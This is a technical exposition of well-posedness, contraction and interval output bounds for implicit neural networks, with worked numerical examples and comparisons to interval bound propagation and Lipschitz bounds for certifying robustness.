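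c = 1 − max(μ(A), 0),

and so has exactly one equilibrium. The maximum with 0 is there because ReLU can switch a neuron off, and a difference in a switched-off neuron decays at rate 1 no matter how negative a_ii is. The argument holds for every input and bias.

### The average iteration

To compute the equilibrium, one can follow the differential equation in small steps. Euler's method moves the state for a time α at its current velocity:

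x^(k+1) = x^(k) + α(−x^(k) + Φ(Ax^(k) + Bu + b))

= (1 − α)x^(k) + αΦ(Ax^(k) + Bu + b).

This is the average iteration, which moves a fraction α of the way to the layer's output. Setting α = 1 gives the plain layer-by-layer iteration.

The step can be surprisingly long. One step multiplies the difference between two states by the matrix (1 − α)I + αSA. In the weighted infinity-norm, row i of this matrix adds up to

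|1 − α + α s_i a_ii| + α s_i Σ_{j≠i} |a_ij| η_j/η_i.

If the number inside the first pair of bars is not negative, the bars can go, and the row sum becomes 1 − α + α s_i r_i. This is at most 1 − α(1 − max(μ(A), 0)), which is below 1 and falls as α grows. The number inside the bars stays non-negative for all slopes as long as α is no larger than

α* = 1/(1 − min_i min(a_ii, 0)).

With this step, each iteration multiplies the distance to the solution by at most 1 − α*(1 − max(μ(A), 0)).

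The single neuron x = ReLU(−3x + 1) has the solution x = 1/4. Starting from 0, the plain iteration cycles between 1 and 0, as it did for A = −2. Here α* = 1/4, and the first averaged step reaches the solution, since ¾·0 + ¼·1 = 1/4. The guaranteed contraction factor is 3/4 because the neuron may start switched off. From x = 1, the averaged iteration gives 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and 0.32, shrinking by a quarter each time, until the neuron switches on and the next step reaches 1/4.

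Jafarpour and colleagues also proved that the average iteration converges in any norm if the one-sided Lipschitz constant of the layer map is below 1 and α is small enough. This general guarantee is much weaker than the one for the weighted infinity-norm. It depends on the condition number κ = (1 + Lip)/(1 − osL), where Lip and osL are the map's ordinary and one-sided Lipschitz constants. At best, it guarantees that each step multiplies the error by a factor of at most about 1 − 1/(4κ²). In the weighted infinity-norm, the factor is 1 − 1/κ∞, where κ∞ is never larger than κ. If κ and κ∞ are both 10, gaining one decimal digit of accuracy takes nearly 1,000 steps under the general guarantee and 22 under the infinity-norm guarantee.

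The shape of the unit ball helps to explain the difference. If a state circles the origin at constant distance, the system's Euclidean measure is 0, but an Euler step follows the tangent off the circle and lengthens the state by a factor √(1 + α²). The unit ball of a weighted infinity-norm is a box, and a short step along one of its flat faces stays on that face. In *Non-Euclidean Monotone Operator Theory and Applications*, Davydov, Jafarpour and colleagues (2023) showed that, in general, when the measure is 0, short steps are guaranteed to converge in a weighted infinity-norm but not in the Euclidean norm.

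Training by gradient descent requires the derivative of the equilibrium with respect to the weights, which involves the matrix G = (I − SA)⁻¹S, where S now holds the activations' slopes at the equilibrium. G satisfies G = S(AG + I), which has the same form as the network's own equation, so the average iteration with α* also computes G. This method only has to store the equilibrium, whereas training an ordinary deep network requires storing the output of every layer.

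### What the weights do

Let A have the rows (0, 10) and (0.01, 0). With equal weights its measure is 10, far above the limit, but this partly reflects the units used for the two neurons' values. If r = η₂/η₁, the weighted row sums are 10r and 0.01/r. At r = 0.0316 both are 0.316, which is below the limit, so the network is well-posed.

Some matrices fail the condition for every choice of weights. Rescaling changes a_ij to a_ij η_j/η_i, and these ratios cancel around any closed loop of connections, so the product of the entries around the loop stays the same. In the example, a signal going from one neuron to the other and back is always multiplied by 10 · 0.01 = 0.1. The best weights split this factor evenly between the two connections, so that each multiplies the signal by √0.1 ≈ 0.316.

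For larger networks, Davydov and colleagues give a general test. Form the matrix M that keeps the diagonal of A and replaces every off-diagonal entry by its absolute value. (They call it the Metzler majorant. It differs from the Metzler part ⌈A⌉, which puts zeros where A has negative off-diagonal entries.) The definition of the measure says that

μ(A) ≤ β exactly when Mη ≤ βη,

coordinate by coordinate. The smallest β that any weights can achieve is the largest real eigenvalue of M, so suitable weights exist exactly when this eigenvalue is below 1. If every neuron influences every other, directly or through a chain of connections, the corresponding eigenvector has only positive entries and supplies the best η. Otherwise it may be possible only to approach the smallest value. One can also search for η by linear programming, since for a fixed β the inequalities are linear in η.

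One example in the paper has two tanh neurons and a matrix A with rows (−0.1, −1.3) and (−0.4, 0.1). With equal weights the measure is 1.2, so the test fails. M has rows (−0.1, 1.3) and (0.4, 0.1). Its largest eigenvalue is 0.728, and the corresponding eigenvector gives η = (1.57, 1). In the norm with these weights, the network contracts at rate 0.272.

### Comparison with earlier conditions

El Ghaoui and colleagues had already proved that the network is well-posed, and that the plain iteration converges, if the spectral radius of |A| is below 1. Here |A| is the matrix of absolute values of A's entries, and its spectral radius is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. They also proposed the stricter condition ‖A‖ < 1 in the unweighted infinity-norm, which is convex and so easier to impose during training. The two conditions are related because the spectral radius of |A| is the smallest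 value that the weighted infinity-norm of A can take, or approach, over all weights.

The 2021 condition therefore replaces a norm with a measure. If no neuron inhibits itself, then M = |A| and the two tests are identical with the best weights, so any gain comes from negative diagonal entries. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, a), the norm condition is |a| + |b| < 1, which is a diamond in the (a, b) plane. The measure condition is a + |b| < 1, which is a wedge with the same tip at a = 1 that extends without limit towards negative a. The extra region comes from averaging. For a fixed α, the iteration contracts when (a, b) lies in a diamond of radius 1/α whose right-hand tip is still at a = 1. As α falls to 0, these diamonds fill the wedge.

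*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) still uses the older test, on the spectral radius of |A|, to ensure that an implicit network used as a controller gives exactly one command for each measurement.

A separate line of work used the Euclidean norm. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, required I − (A + Aᵀ)/2 to be positive definite. Jafarpour and colleagues point out that this is the condition μ₂(A) < 1, where the Euclidean matrix measure μ₂(A) is the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, added a positive weight for each neuron. In their example, A has rows (0, p) and (0, q). The unweighted condition requires p² < 4(1 − q), while the weighted one requires only q < 1, which is also necessary for ReLU.

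The table shows the values of all six conditions for four matrices. A matrix satisfies a condition if the value is below 1, and "best weights" means the smallest value that any choice of weights can reach or approach.

| Quantity that must be below 1 | A = −3 | Rows (0, 10), (0.01, 0) | Rows (0, −1), (2, 0) | Rows (0.5, 0), (3, −2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ‖A‖, equal weights | 3 | 10 | 2 | 5.5 |
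| Spectral radius of \|A\| | 3 | 0.316 | 1.41 | 2.5 |
| μ(A), equal weights | −3 | 10 | 2 | 0.5 |
| μ(A), best weights | −3 | 0.316 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| μ₂(A), equal weights | −3 | 5.01 | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| μ₂(A), best weights | −3 | 0.316 | 0 | 0.5 |

With equal weights, neither the infinity-norm measure nor the Euclidean one is always better, as the last two columns show. With the best weights, the Euclidean condition is more permissive. Davydov and colleagues proved that every matrix that passes the weighted infinity-norm test also passes the weighted Euclidean test, but the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (2, 0) passes only the Euclidean test. Its first neuron excites the second, which inhibits the first, so a disturbance that goes round the loop returns with its sign reversed and partly cancels itself. The Euclidean measure accounts for this cancellation, while the infinity-norm measure uses absolute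 values and so gives the same result as if the loop reinforced the disturbance. *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) extends the Euclidean approach by using a full matrix of norm weights instead of one weight per neuron.

So the infinity-norm condition needs a justification other than generality. One is that its norm matches the disturbance, in which each of d inputs can change by up to ε. The Euclidean length of such a change can reach ε√d, so a Euclidean Lipschitz constant must be multiplied by √d before it applies to this box of inputs. For a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, which has 3,072 inputs, the factor is about 55.

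The condition also still holds when connections are removed. Setting an off-diagonal entry of A to zero can only lower the row sums, so engineers can prune a network to save computation without losing the guarantee. The Euclidean condition can fail after such a removal. Davydov and colleagues give the example of a matrix with rows (0, −1, 1), (1, 0, 15) and (−1, −15, 0), for which μ₂(A) = 0, well inside the limit. Setting the −15 to zero leaves a matrix with an eigenvalue of about 2.2, and a ReLU network with that matrix is no longer well-posed.

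### A bound on the Lipschitz constant

The contraction rate also limits how far the output can move. Per unit of change in the input, the velocity changes by at most ‖B‖, so the equilibrium moves by at most ‖B‖/c, and the output y = Cx + c by at most ‖C‖ times as much (the c in this last formula is the output offset, not the rate). Substituting the rate gives

L = ‖B‖ ‖C‖ / (1 − max(μ(A), 0)).

This L can be used directly in the margin test.

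The norms of B and C must include the weights. B maps an input, measured in the ordinary infinity-norm, to a state measured in the weighted one, so ‖B‖ = max_i Σ_j |b_ij|/η_i. C maps the state to an output, so ‖C‖ = max_i Σ_j |c_ij| η_j. Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Training and Verification of Implicit Neural Networks*, give a simpler bound that uses ordinary norms and multiplies by the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. This bound can be far looser. One example is a ReLU network with the earlier matrix, whose rows are (0, 10) and (0.01, 0). The input enters the first neuron with weight 1, and the output is read from the second. The network's actual Lipschitz constant is 0.011. The weighted norms give a bound of 0.046, and the simpler version gives 46.

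The weights that minimise μ(A) do not always give the smallest bound. In this example, lowering η₂/η₁ from 0.0316 to 0.02 raises μ(A) from 0.316 to 0.5 but reduces the bound from 0.046 to 0.040, because it also reduces ‖C‖.

El Ghaoui and colleagues had a bound of the same form, with ‖A‖ in place of max(μ(A), 0). For one neuron with A = −0.5 and B = C = 1, their bound is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, the new one is 1, and the true constant for ReLU is 2/3. But they also had a more detailed bound, which limits the effect of each input on each output separately. It is the matrix

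|C|(I − |A|)⁻¹|B|,

and in the two-neuron example it gives exactly 0.011. When no neuron inhibits itself, this matrix is never looser than the single number L. The 2021 bound has the advantage for networks with self-inhibition, including all those for which the spectral radius of |A| is too large for the older formula to apply. Davydov, Jafarpour and colleagues later derived sharper infinity-norm constants in their 2023 paper.

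### Building the condition into the weights

During training, every update changes A and could push μ(A) above 1. Rather than check and correct A after each update, Jafarpour and colleagues write it as

A = T − diag(|T|1) + γI,

where T is an arbitrary square matrix, |T|1 is the vector of its absolute row sums, and γ is a chosen limit below 1. Training adjusts T freely, and μ(A) ≤ γ always holds for equal weights. The off-diagonal entries of A are those of T. The diagonal entry is t_ii − Σ_j |t_ij| + γ, so when the other absolute values in the row are added back, only t_ii − |t_ii| + γ remains, which is at most γ.

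For example, if T has the rows (1, 2) and (−3, 1) and γ = 0.9, the absolute row sums are 3 and 4, and the formula gives A the rows (−1.1, 2) and (−3, −2.1). The self-inhibition on the diagonal offsets the incoming connections just enough for both rows to meet the limit: −1.1 + 2 = 0.9 and −2.1 + 3 = 0.9.

The formula can produce every matrix A with μ(A) ≤ γ. A given A is obtained by keeping its off-diagonal entries and setting t_ii = ½(a_ii + Σ_{j≠i} |a_ij| − γ). This number is never positive, so substituting it into the formula returns A. The formula also preserves the structure of a circular convolution, in which a small filter slides over an image whose opposite edges are joined, so it works for image networks.

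For ReLU networks, fixing equal weights excludes no functions that the weighted condition allows, even though equal weights failed in the earlier example. Because ReLU(sz) = s·ReLU(z) for every positive s, El Ghaoui and colleagues could rescale the hidden state without changing the function the network computes. In the example, dividing each x_i by η_i and rescaling B and C to match turns the rows (0, 10) and (0.01, 0) into (0, 0.316) and (0.316, 0), which satisfy the condition with equal weights. The argument fails for tanh and the sigmoid because scaling their input does not scale their output by the same factor.

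The Euclidean conditions have similar formulas. Winston and Kolter write A = (1 − m)I − VᵀV + Z − Zᵀ, where V and Z are arbitrary and m is a positive margin. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) builds on this formula. Revay and colleagues extend it to weighted norms and to a prescribed Lipschitz constant. Their formula avoids working directly with the matrix inequalities behind their conditions, which they report is slow even for networks of about 100 neurons. Such formulas remove much of the infinity norm's computational advantage in training, but not in checking a network that someone else has trained.

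### What the condition costs

The infinity-norm condition is sufficient but not necessary. For ReLU networks, the exact condition is that I − A is a P-matrix, which means that its determinant is positive and stays positive when any set of rows and the matching columns are deleted. For example, the matrix A with rows (0, −1) and (2, 0) meets the exact condition, since I − A has diagonal entries of 1 and a determinant of 3, but it fails the infinity-norm condition with any weights. However, checking whether a large matrix is a P-matrix is NP-hard, as Davydov and colleagues note, so the exact condition is of little use in training.

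The condition mainly excludes networks in which excitation and inhibition balance each other. These networks may be stable, but the measure adds the strengths of both kinds of connection instead of letting them cancel, so training must either weaken the connections or add self-inhibition. Self-inhibition slows the computation. A neuron with a_ii = −9 limits α* to 1/10 for the whole network, so the guaranteed contraction factor is at best 0.9 per step.

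The choice of γ involves a further trade-off. A value near 1 admits more matrices but weakens the Lipschitz bound, whose denominator can fall to 1 − γ. With γ = 0.95, the factor multiplying ‖B‖‖C‖ can reach 20, and with γ = 0 it is 1. Going below 0 restricts A further without improving the bound. The restriction does little harm on an easy task. NEMON with γ = 0.95 correctly classified 97.7% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test set, about the same as Winston and Kolter's model.

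## December 2021: the embedded network and its guaranteed output box

The condition μ(A) < 1 ensures that an implicit network gives exactly one output for each input. In December 2021 Jafarpour and colleagues showed that the same condition makes the outputs easy to bound. They built a second implicit network with twice as many neurons, which takes the corners u̲ and ū of the input box and returns two vectors, y̲ and ȳ. If μ(A) < 1 for some positive weights η, this embedded network also has exactly one solution, and the box from y̲ to ȳ contains every output of the original network for inputs between u̲ and ū.

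### The construction

The lower bound on the hidden state satisfies

x̲ = Φ(⌈A⌉x̲ + ⌊A⌋x̄ + B⁺u̲ + B⁻ū + b).

This places the continuous-time splitting for linear systems inside the activation. The negative connections between neurons, ⌊A⌋, multiply the upper bounds, and the Metzler part ⌈A⌉, which includes the whole diagonal, multiplies the lower bounds. The input terms B⁺u̲ + B⁻ū are the same as in interval bound propagation.

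The upper bound satisfies the same equation with lower and upper exchanged:

x̄ = Φ(⌈A⌉x̄ + ⌊A⌋x̲ + B⁺ū + B⁻u̲ + b).

Because x̄ appears in the equation for x̲ and x̲ in the equation for x̄, one has to solve the two together. The output bounds then follow directly:

y̲ = C⁺x̲ + C⁻x̄ + c

ȳ = C⁺x̄ + C⁻x̲ + c.

Here C splits entirely by sign, because the output does not feed back into the state.

A decomposition function, especially a tight one, is hard to write down for most nonlinear systems, but not for implicit networks. Each activation function acts on one neuron and is nondecreasing, so the smallest value of φ over a face of the box is φ applied to the smallest value of its argument, and that argument is linear. The formula above therefore gives the tight decomposition function for dx/dt = −x + Φ(Ax + Bu + b).

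Jafarpour and colleagues illustrate the method with two ReLU neurons. A has the rows (−1/4, −1/4) and (3/4, −1/4), B has the rows (1/2, 1) and (1, 1/2), C is the identity, and there are no offsets. The first input lies in [0, 1/3] and the second in [1, 2]. Each neuron inhibits itself, the first excites the second, and the second inhibits the first. Only this last connection makes a lower bound depend on an upper bound. All the entries of B are positive, so the lower equations use the input corner (0, 1), for which Bu̲ = (1, 1/2), and the upper equations use (1/3, 2), for which Bū = (13/6, 4/3). Written out, the embedded network is

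x̲₁ = ReLU(−¼x̲₁ − ¼x̄₂ + 1)

x̲₂ = ReLU(¾x̲₁ − ¼x̲₂ + ½)

x̄₁ = ReLU(−¼x̄₁ − ¼x̲₂ + 13/6)

x̄₂ = ReLU(¾x̄₁ − ¼x̄₂ + 4/3).

If all four neurons are on, ReLU changes nothing and these are four linear equations. Their solution is x̲ = (13/33, 21/33) and x̄ = (53/33, 67/33). All four values are positive, which confirms that the neurons are on. The hidden state is therefore guaranteed to lie in the box [0.394, 1.606] × [0.636, 2.030], and so is the output, since C is the identity.

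### Why the solution exists and the box is valid

Stack x̲ and x̄ into a single vector of length 2n. The embedded network is then an ordinary implicit network whose hidden matrix consists of four blocks:

| | x̲ | x̄ |
|---|---|---|
| Equation for x̲ | ⌈A⌉ | ⌊A⌋ |
| Equation for x̄ | ⌊A⌋ | ⌈A⌉ |

Suppose both copies of neuron i have the weight η_i. As in the linear case, moving a negative connection a_ij to the other block preserves its absolute value and its weight ratio η_j/η_i, and a_ii stays on the diagonal. Each row therefore contributes the same amount to the measure as the corresponding row of A, so the doubled matrix and A have the same measure. In the example, the two rows of A contribute 0 and 1/2. The rows of the doubled matrix are (−1/4, 0, 0, −1/4), (3/4, −1/4, 0, 0), (0, −1/4, −1/4, 0) and (0, 0, 3/4, −1/4), which contribute 0, 1/2, 0 and 1/2.

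Everything that μ(A) < 1 implies for the original network now also holds for the embedded network. It has exactly one solution, and the average iteration converges to it from any starting point. The largest safe step α* is the same for both networks because it depends only on the diagonal, which is unchanged. The guaranteed contraction factor, 1 − α*(1 − max(μ(A), 0)), is also the same. In the example, α* = 4/5 and the factor is 0.6.

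It remains to show that the solution bounds the true state. Take any input u in the box and run the average iteration on both networks side by side, starting from x̲^(0) ≤ x^(0) ≤ x̄^(0). Suppose that the order holds after k steps. Let S be the diagonal matrix of activation slopes, between 0 and 1, that relate the change in each neuron's value to the change in its argument. Subtracting the lower equation from the original one gives

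x^(k+1) − x̲^(k+1) = [(1 − α)I + αS⌈A⌉](x^(k) − x̲^(k)) + αS|⌊A⌋|(x̄^(k) − x^(k)) + αSB⁺(u − u̲) + αS|B⁻|(ū − u).

Each difference on the right is non-negative, either by assumption or because u lies in the input box. The matrices that multiply them are also non-negative when α ≤ α*. This condition is needed only for the diagonal entries of the first matrix, 1 − α + αs_i a_ii, which could otherwise be negative if a neuron inhibits itself. The lower bound therefore stays below the true state at step k + 1, and the same calculation with signs reversed shows that the upper bound stays above it.

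A single neuron shows why the step size matters. Let x = ReLU(−2x + 1), whose solution is 1/3, and start from the interval [0, 1/2]. A full step with α = 1 moves the lower bound to 1 and the upper bound to 0, which reverses their order. A step with α* = 1/3 moves both bounds to 1/3.

As k grows, the three sequences converge to their equilibria, and limits preserve their order, so x̲ ≤ x ≤ x̄. The limits do not depend on the starting points, so the proof can start every sequence at zero. Since u was arbitrary, x̲ and x̄ bound the state for every input in the box, and the output equations convert these bounds into bounds on y.

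Davydov and colleagues restated the theorem in April 2022 in terms of inclusion functions. If the input box has zero width, the output box is the exact output, because ⌈A⌉ + ⌊A⌋ = A and the pair (x, x) then solves the embedded equations. If one input box lies inside another, its output box lies inside the other's output box, by the same order argument applied to two pairs of bounds.

The proof uses the infinity-norm condition, and the Euclidean condition would not be enough. For example, the matrix A with rows (0, −1) and (2, 0) satisfies the Euclidean condition but fails the infinity-norm condition for any choice of norm weights. With ReLU activations and a constant input of 3 to the first neuron, the network has exactly one solution, (1, 2). The embedded network for this single input has that solution too, but its equations are also solved by x̲ = (0, 0) and x̄ = (3, 6). The first neuron's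 lower value is then ReLU(−6 + 3) = 0 and its upper value is ReLU(0 + 3) = 3. An iteration could therefore settle on a box of size 3 by 6 even though the input is known exactly. Jafarpour and colleagues left the extension to networks trained under Euclidean conditions, such as those of Winston and Kolter, to future work. A NEMON network satisfies the infinity-norm condition by design, so its embedded network is well-posed for every input box.

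### Running the iteration

One step of the embedded iteration multiplies each entry of A by one lower bound and one upper bound, which is twice the work of a step of the original iteration. The guaranteed contraction factor is the same for both, so a given accuracy takes about the same number of steps. Jafarpour and colleagues accordingly put the cost of the box at two forward passes through the network, whatever the number of inputs. In the example, starting from zero, the bounds develop as follows:

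| Step | Bounds on x₁ | Bounds on x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.800, 1.733] | [0.400, 1.067] |
| 2 | [0.587, 1.653] | [0.880, 2.107] |
| 4 | [0.388, 1.583] | [0.627, 2.001] |
| 8 | [0.394, 1.606] | [0.636, 2.030] |

The intermediate boxes are not guaranteed to contain the network's output. After two steps the lower bound on x₂ is 0.880, but the input (0, 1) gives x₂ = 0.786. The induction only guarantees that the box at step k contains the original network's state at step k of its own iteration, and that state may still be far from equilibrium. Anyone who stops early has to allow for the remaining distance to equilibrium.

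There are two simple ways to get valid bounds after finitely many steps. The first is to widen the last box. With a contraction factor q, its distance to the limit is at most q/(1 − q) times the length of the last step. In the example this multiple is 1.5, and the last of the eight steps changed no bound by more than 0.002, so widening the box by 0.003 on every side is enough. The second is to start from a large box that a single step maps into itself, such as [0, 3] × [0, 3], which becomes [0.2, 1.733] × [0.4, 2.867]. Because the iteration preserves inclusion, each later box lies inside the one before and contains the limit box, so one can stop at any step and still have valid bounds.

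### Never larger than the Lipschitz box

The Lipschitz constant from the 2021 theory, L = ‖B‖‖C‖/(1 − max(μ(A), 0)), also bounds the outputs. If u is a nominal input and ε is the largest distance from u to a point of the input box, the outputs lie in a cube of half-width Lε around f(u). The embedded box always lies inside this cube, because the equilibria for two inputs are at most ‖B‖/(1 − max(μ(A), 0)) times as far apart as the inputs. Jafarpour and colleagues proved this bound, from which L follows, for perturbed fixed points in general.

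Apply this bound to the embedded network, with the pair (u̲, ū) as one input and the pair (u, u) as the other. For (u, u), the embedded solution is (x, x), where x is the network's true state. The distance between the two input pairs is the larger of the distances from u to u̲ and from u to ū, which is ε. The input matrix of the embedded network has the blocks B⁺ and B⁻ in each row, so its row sums of absolute values, and hence its norm, are the same as those of B. Its measure is μ(A). Both x̲ and x̄ therefore lie within

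‖B‖ε / (1 − max(μ(A), 0))

of x in the weighted norm. The doubled output matrix has the same norm as C, so y̲ and ȳ lie within Lε of f(u) in every coordinate.

The value of L depends on the weights η, and the best weights for one network may be poor for another. The embedded equations do not contain η, which is used only to prove that a solution exists. Because the argument above works for every η with μ(A) < 1, the embedded box lies inside the Lipschitz cubes for all such weights, and there is no need to search for the best ones. In the two-neuron example, equal weights give L = 1.5/(1 − 0.5) = 3, and the best weights, η = (1, 1.2), lower this only to 2.88.

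The widths w = x̄ − x̲ show where the improvement comes from. Subtracting the lower equation from the upper one gives, for each neuron,

w_i = s_i (Mw + |B|(ū − u̲))_i,

where s_i is the slope of the activation between the neuron's two arguments and M, as before, is A with its off-diagonal entries replaced by their absolute values. The widths are largest when every slope is 1, so

w ≤ (I − M)⁻¹|B|(ū − u̲).

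This bound treats every neuron and every input separately. It has the same form as the detailed sensitivity matrix of El Ghaoui and colleagues, but with M in place of |A|, which makes the bound tighter when neurons inhibit themselves.

The actual box can be smaller still, because the slopes depend on the input. For the neuron x = ReLU(u − 5) with u in [0, 1], u − 5 is negative at both endpoints, so s = 0 and the embedded box is the single point 0. The Lipschitz constant is 1, which gives an interval of width 1, because a global constant must also cover inputs above 5. The embedded box is also narrower than the Lipschitz interval for tanh neurons near the flat ends of their curve.

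The guarantee covers only the constant L given by the formula. A sharper constant, computed for the particular input box, can produce a smaller output box than the embedded network does. For the steering network, the best Lipschitz constant over the input box gave [5, 17], while interval bound propagation gave [0, 22]. The embedded network also gives [0, 22], because it reproduces interval bound propagation for feedforward networks.

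### The example in full

The two-neuron network is small enough to solve exactly. With both neurons on, x = (I − A)⁻¹Bu, which gives

x₁ = (3u₁ + 9u₂)/14

x₂ = (13u₁ + 11u₂)/14.

Both expressions are positive throughout the input box, so the assumption holds. Both also increase with each input, so the corner (0, 1) gives their smallest values, 9/14 and 11/14, and the corner (1/3, 2) gives their largest, 19/14 and 79/42. The reachable set is a parallelogram, and the smallest box around it is [0.643, 1.357] × [0.786, 1.881].

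For the Lipschitz box, Jafarpour and colleagues use the nominal input (1/4, 3/2), whose output is (1.018, 1.411). Every input in the input box is within 1/2 of the nominal input in each coordinate, so with L = 3 the Lipschitz box has a half-width of 1.5.

They also adapted interval bound propagation to the implicit equation, by splitting all of A by sign, including the diagonal. In each neuron's equation, the self-inhibition of −1/4 then multiplies the opposite bound, which makes the result looser. The four equations become

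x̲₁ = ReLU(−¼x̄₁ − ¼x̄₂ + 1)

x̲₂ = ReLU(¾x̲₁ − ¼x̄₂ + ½)

x̄₁ = ReLU(−¼x̲₁ − ¼x̲₂ + 13/6)

x̄₂ = ReLU(¾x̄₁ − ¼x̲₂ + 4/3).

If both lower bounds are 0, the upper bounds are x̄₁ = 13/6 and x̄₂ = ¾·13/6 + 4/3 = 71/24. With these values, the ReLU arguments in the first two equations are about −0.28 and −0.24, so both lower bounds are 0, as assumed. The solution is unique because the spectral radius of |A| is 0.683, which is less than 1. The output box is [0, 2.167] × [0, 2.958].

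The paper reports a smaller box for this method, [0.034, 1.727] × [0, 2.103], but this box does not satisfy the paper's equation. Inserting the reported lower bounds into the equation for x̄₁ gives 2.158, not 1.727. The reported numbers solve a system that counts each neuron's self-inhibition twice, once with its own bound and once with the opposite bound, which suggests an error in the code behind the example. That system would not give valid bounds, since for the single input (0, 1) it returns (0.564, 0.615), while the network's output is (0.643, 0.786).

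| Method | Bounds on y₁ | Bounds on y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | [0.643, 1.357] | [0.786, 1.881] |
| Embedded network, u₂ cut in half | [0.483, 1.517] | [0.690, 1.977] |
| Embedded network | [0.394, 1.606] | [0.636, 2.030] |
| Interval bound propagation, solved correctly | [0, 2.167] | [0, 2.958] |
| Lipschitz bound, L = 3 | [−0.482, 2.518] | [−0.089, 2.911] |

The correction leaves the ranking by width unchanged and increases the embedded network's lead over interval bound propagation. The printed box lies entirely inside the Lipschitz box, but the correct one extends slightly beyond it, with an upper limit of 2.958 for y₂ instead of 2.911.

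The embedded box is 1.70 times as wide as necessary for y₁ and 1.27 times as wide as necessary for y₂. The loop between the two neurons accounts for a factor of 1.27 in both. In A, the loop multiplies a disturbance by ¾ · (−¼) = −3/16, which partly cancels it, but the widths depend on M, where the factor is +3/16. The determinant is therefore (5/4)² + 3/16 = 28/16 for I − A but (5/4)² − 3/16 = 22/16 for I − M, and the ratio 28/22 is about 1.27. The bounds on y₁ are wider by a further factor of 1.33 because each input raises the first neuron directly and lowers it through the second neuron's inhibition. These effects partly cancel in the network, but the widths add them.

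Both losses disappear if A has no negative off-diagonal entries (no neuron inhibits another) and B has no negative entries. The lower and upper equations then separate, each is the original network evaluated at one corner of the input box, and the resulting box is exact. In other cases, splitting the input box helps, as it did for the steering network. Cutting the range of u₂ at 1.5 and taking the smallest box around the two results removes between a third and two fifths of the excess width but doubles the computation.

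### Comparing two scores directly

A classifier needs to know which score is largest. The obvious test on the output box is whether the lower bound on the correct class i exceeds the upper bound on every other class j:

y̲_i − ȳ_j > 0.

Any input that passes the Lipschitz margin test with constant L also passes this one, since each bound is within Lε of the nominal score. But this test compares the worst case for one score with the worst case for another, and these may require different hidden states.

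Jafarpour and colleagues therefore bound the differences themselves. They define the relative classifier variable z, which has one entry y_i − y_j for each competing class j. It is a linear function of the hidden state, z = TCx + Tc, where T is a matrix of zeros, ones and minus ones that performs the subtractions. The lower bound on z is

z̲ = (TC)⁺x̲ + (TC)⁻x̄ + Tc.

If every entry is positive, no input in the box changes the label. Gowal and colleagues had taken the same step for feedforward networks when they merged the last layer with the comparison of scores. Jafarpour and colleagues called the variable novel in the first version of the paper, but dropped the word from the abstract of the version published in June 2022. Davydov and colleagues attribute the variable's definition in part to earlier work on training feedforward networks.

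One can calculate the gain neuron by neuron. Suppose that hidden neuron k enters the two scores with the weights c_ik and c_jk. If both are positive, the separate bounds put the neuron at its lower limit in y_i and at its upper limit in y_j, although it can have only one value at a time. Taking the difference of the weights first removes this contradiction and raises the lower bound on y_i − y_j by

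min(|c_ik|, |c_jk|) · (x̄_k − x̲_k).

The gain is the same if both weights are negative, and zero if they have opposite signs. Bounding the relative variable therefore certifies every input that the separate bounds certify, and usually more, because the scores of a trained classifier typically share many hidden neurons.

The two-neuron example shows the effect if the hidden layer stays the same but the scores are y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁. The separate bounds are y̲₁ = 0.394 + 0.636 = 1.030 and ȳ₂ = 1.606, so the obvious test fails by 0.576. The relative variable y₁ − y₂ = x₂ has a positive lower bound, 0.636, so the label is certified. The Lipschitz test fails because ‖C‖ = 2 raises L to 6, which makes 2Lε = 6, and the nominal margin is 1.411.

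With the original scores, y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂, the relative variable brings no gain, because no hidden neuron enters both. The exact solution gives

y₂ − y₁ = (10u₁ + 2u₂)/14,

which is at least 1/7 for every input in the box, so the network always prefers the second class. The embedded network only establishes that y₂ − y₁ is at least 0.636 − 1.606 = −0.970. The information that the two neurons rise together is already missing from the box for the hidden state, and no rearrangement of the output layer can recover it. Jafarpour and colleagues suggest changing the coordinates of the hidden state before bounding it, a technique that Abate and Coogan had used for other mixed monotone systems earlier in 2021.

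## 2022: how the embedded network relates to interval bound propagation

The embedded network and interval bound propagation both split weights by sign and compute a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. In 2022 Davydov and colleagues proved three theorems about how the two methods' bounds compare with each other and with Lipschitz bounds.

The first theorem is about the tight inclusion function, which both methods approximate. It states that the widest output interval is at most L times as wide as the widest input interval, where L is the local Lipschitz constant, the smallest constant valid inside the input box. This holds because the tight lower and upper bounds on an output are values the network takes at two inputs in the box. These inputs differ by at most the width of the box, so the two values differ by at most L times that width.

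The tight interval can be much narrower. For example, the network y = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) computes the absolute value of u. If u lies in [−1, 1], the local Lipschitz constant is 1 and the input interval has width 2, so the theorem's upper bound on the width is 2. The true range is [0, 1], which has width 1.

The theorem does not extend to the boxes that practical methods compute. In the same example, IBP bounds each ReLU by [0, 1] and adds the two intervals to get [0, 2], which is as wide as the Lipschitz bound. For the steering network, IBP's interval was wider than the Lipschitz one. The theorem is therefore a reason to look for good inclusion functions, but it doesn't show that IBP or the embedded network provides one.

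### Feedforward networks: the same box

The second theorem covers feedforward networks written as implicit ones, with all the layers in one long vector x. By this theorem, the matrix A always satisfies μ(A) < 1, however large the network's weights are.

The norm weights make this possible. If every neuron in layer ℓ has the norm weight r^ℓ, for some number r, then the ratio η_j/η_i is 1/r for every connection, because a neuron in layer ℓ receives signals only from layer ℓ − 1. Each neuron's row then contributes its unweighted absolute row sum divided by r, so μ(A) is below 1 if r is larger than every unweighted sum. For example, in the chain x₁ = ReLU(u), x₂ = ReLU(10x₁), x₃ = ReLU(10x₂), μ(A) is 10 with equal norm weights and 0.5 with the weights 1, 20 and 400. This works because a feedforward network has no closed loops of connections.

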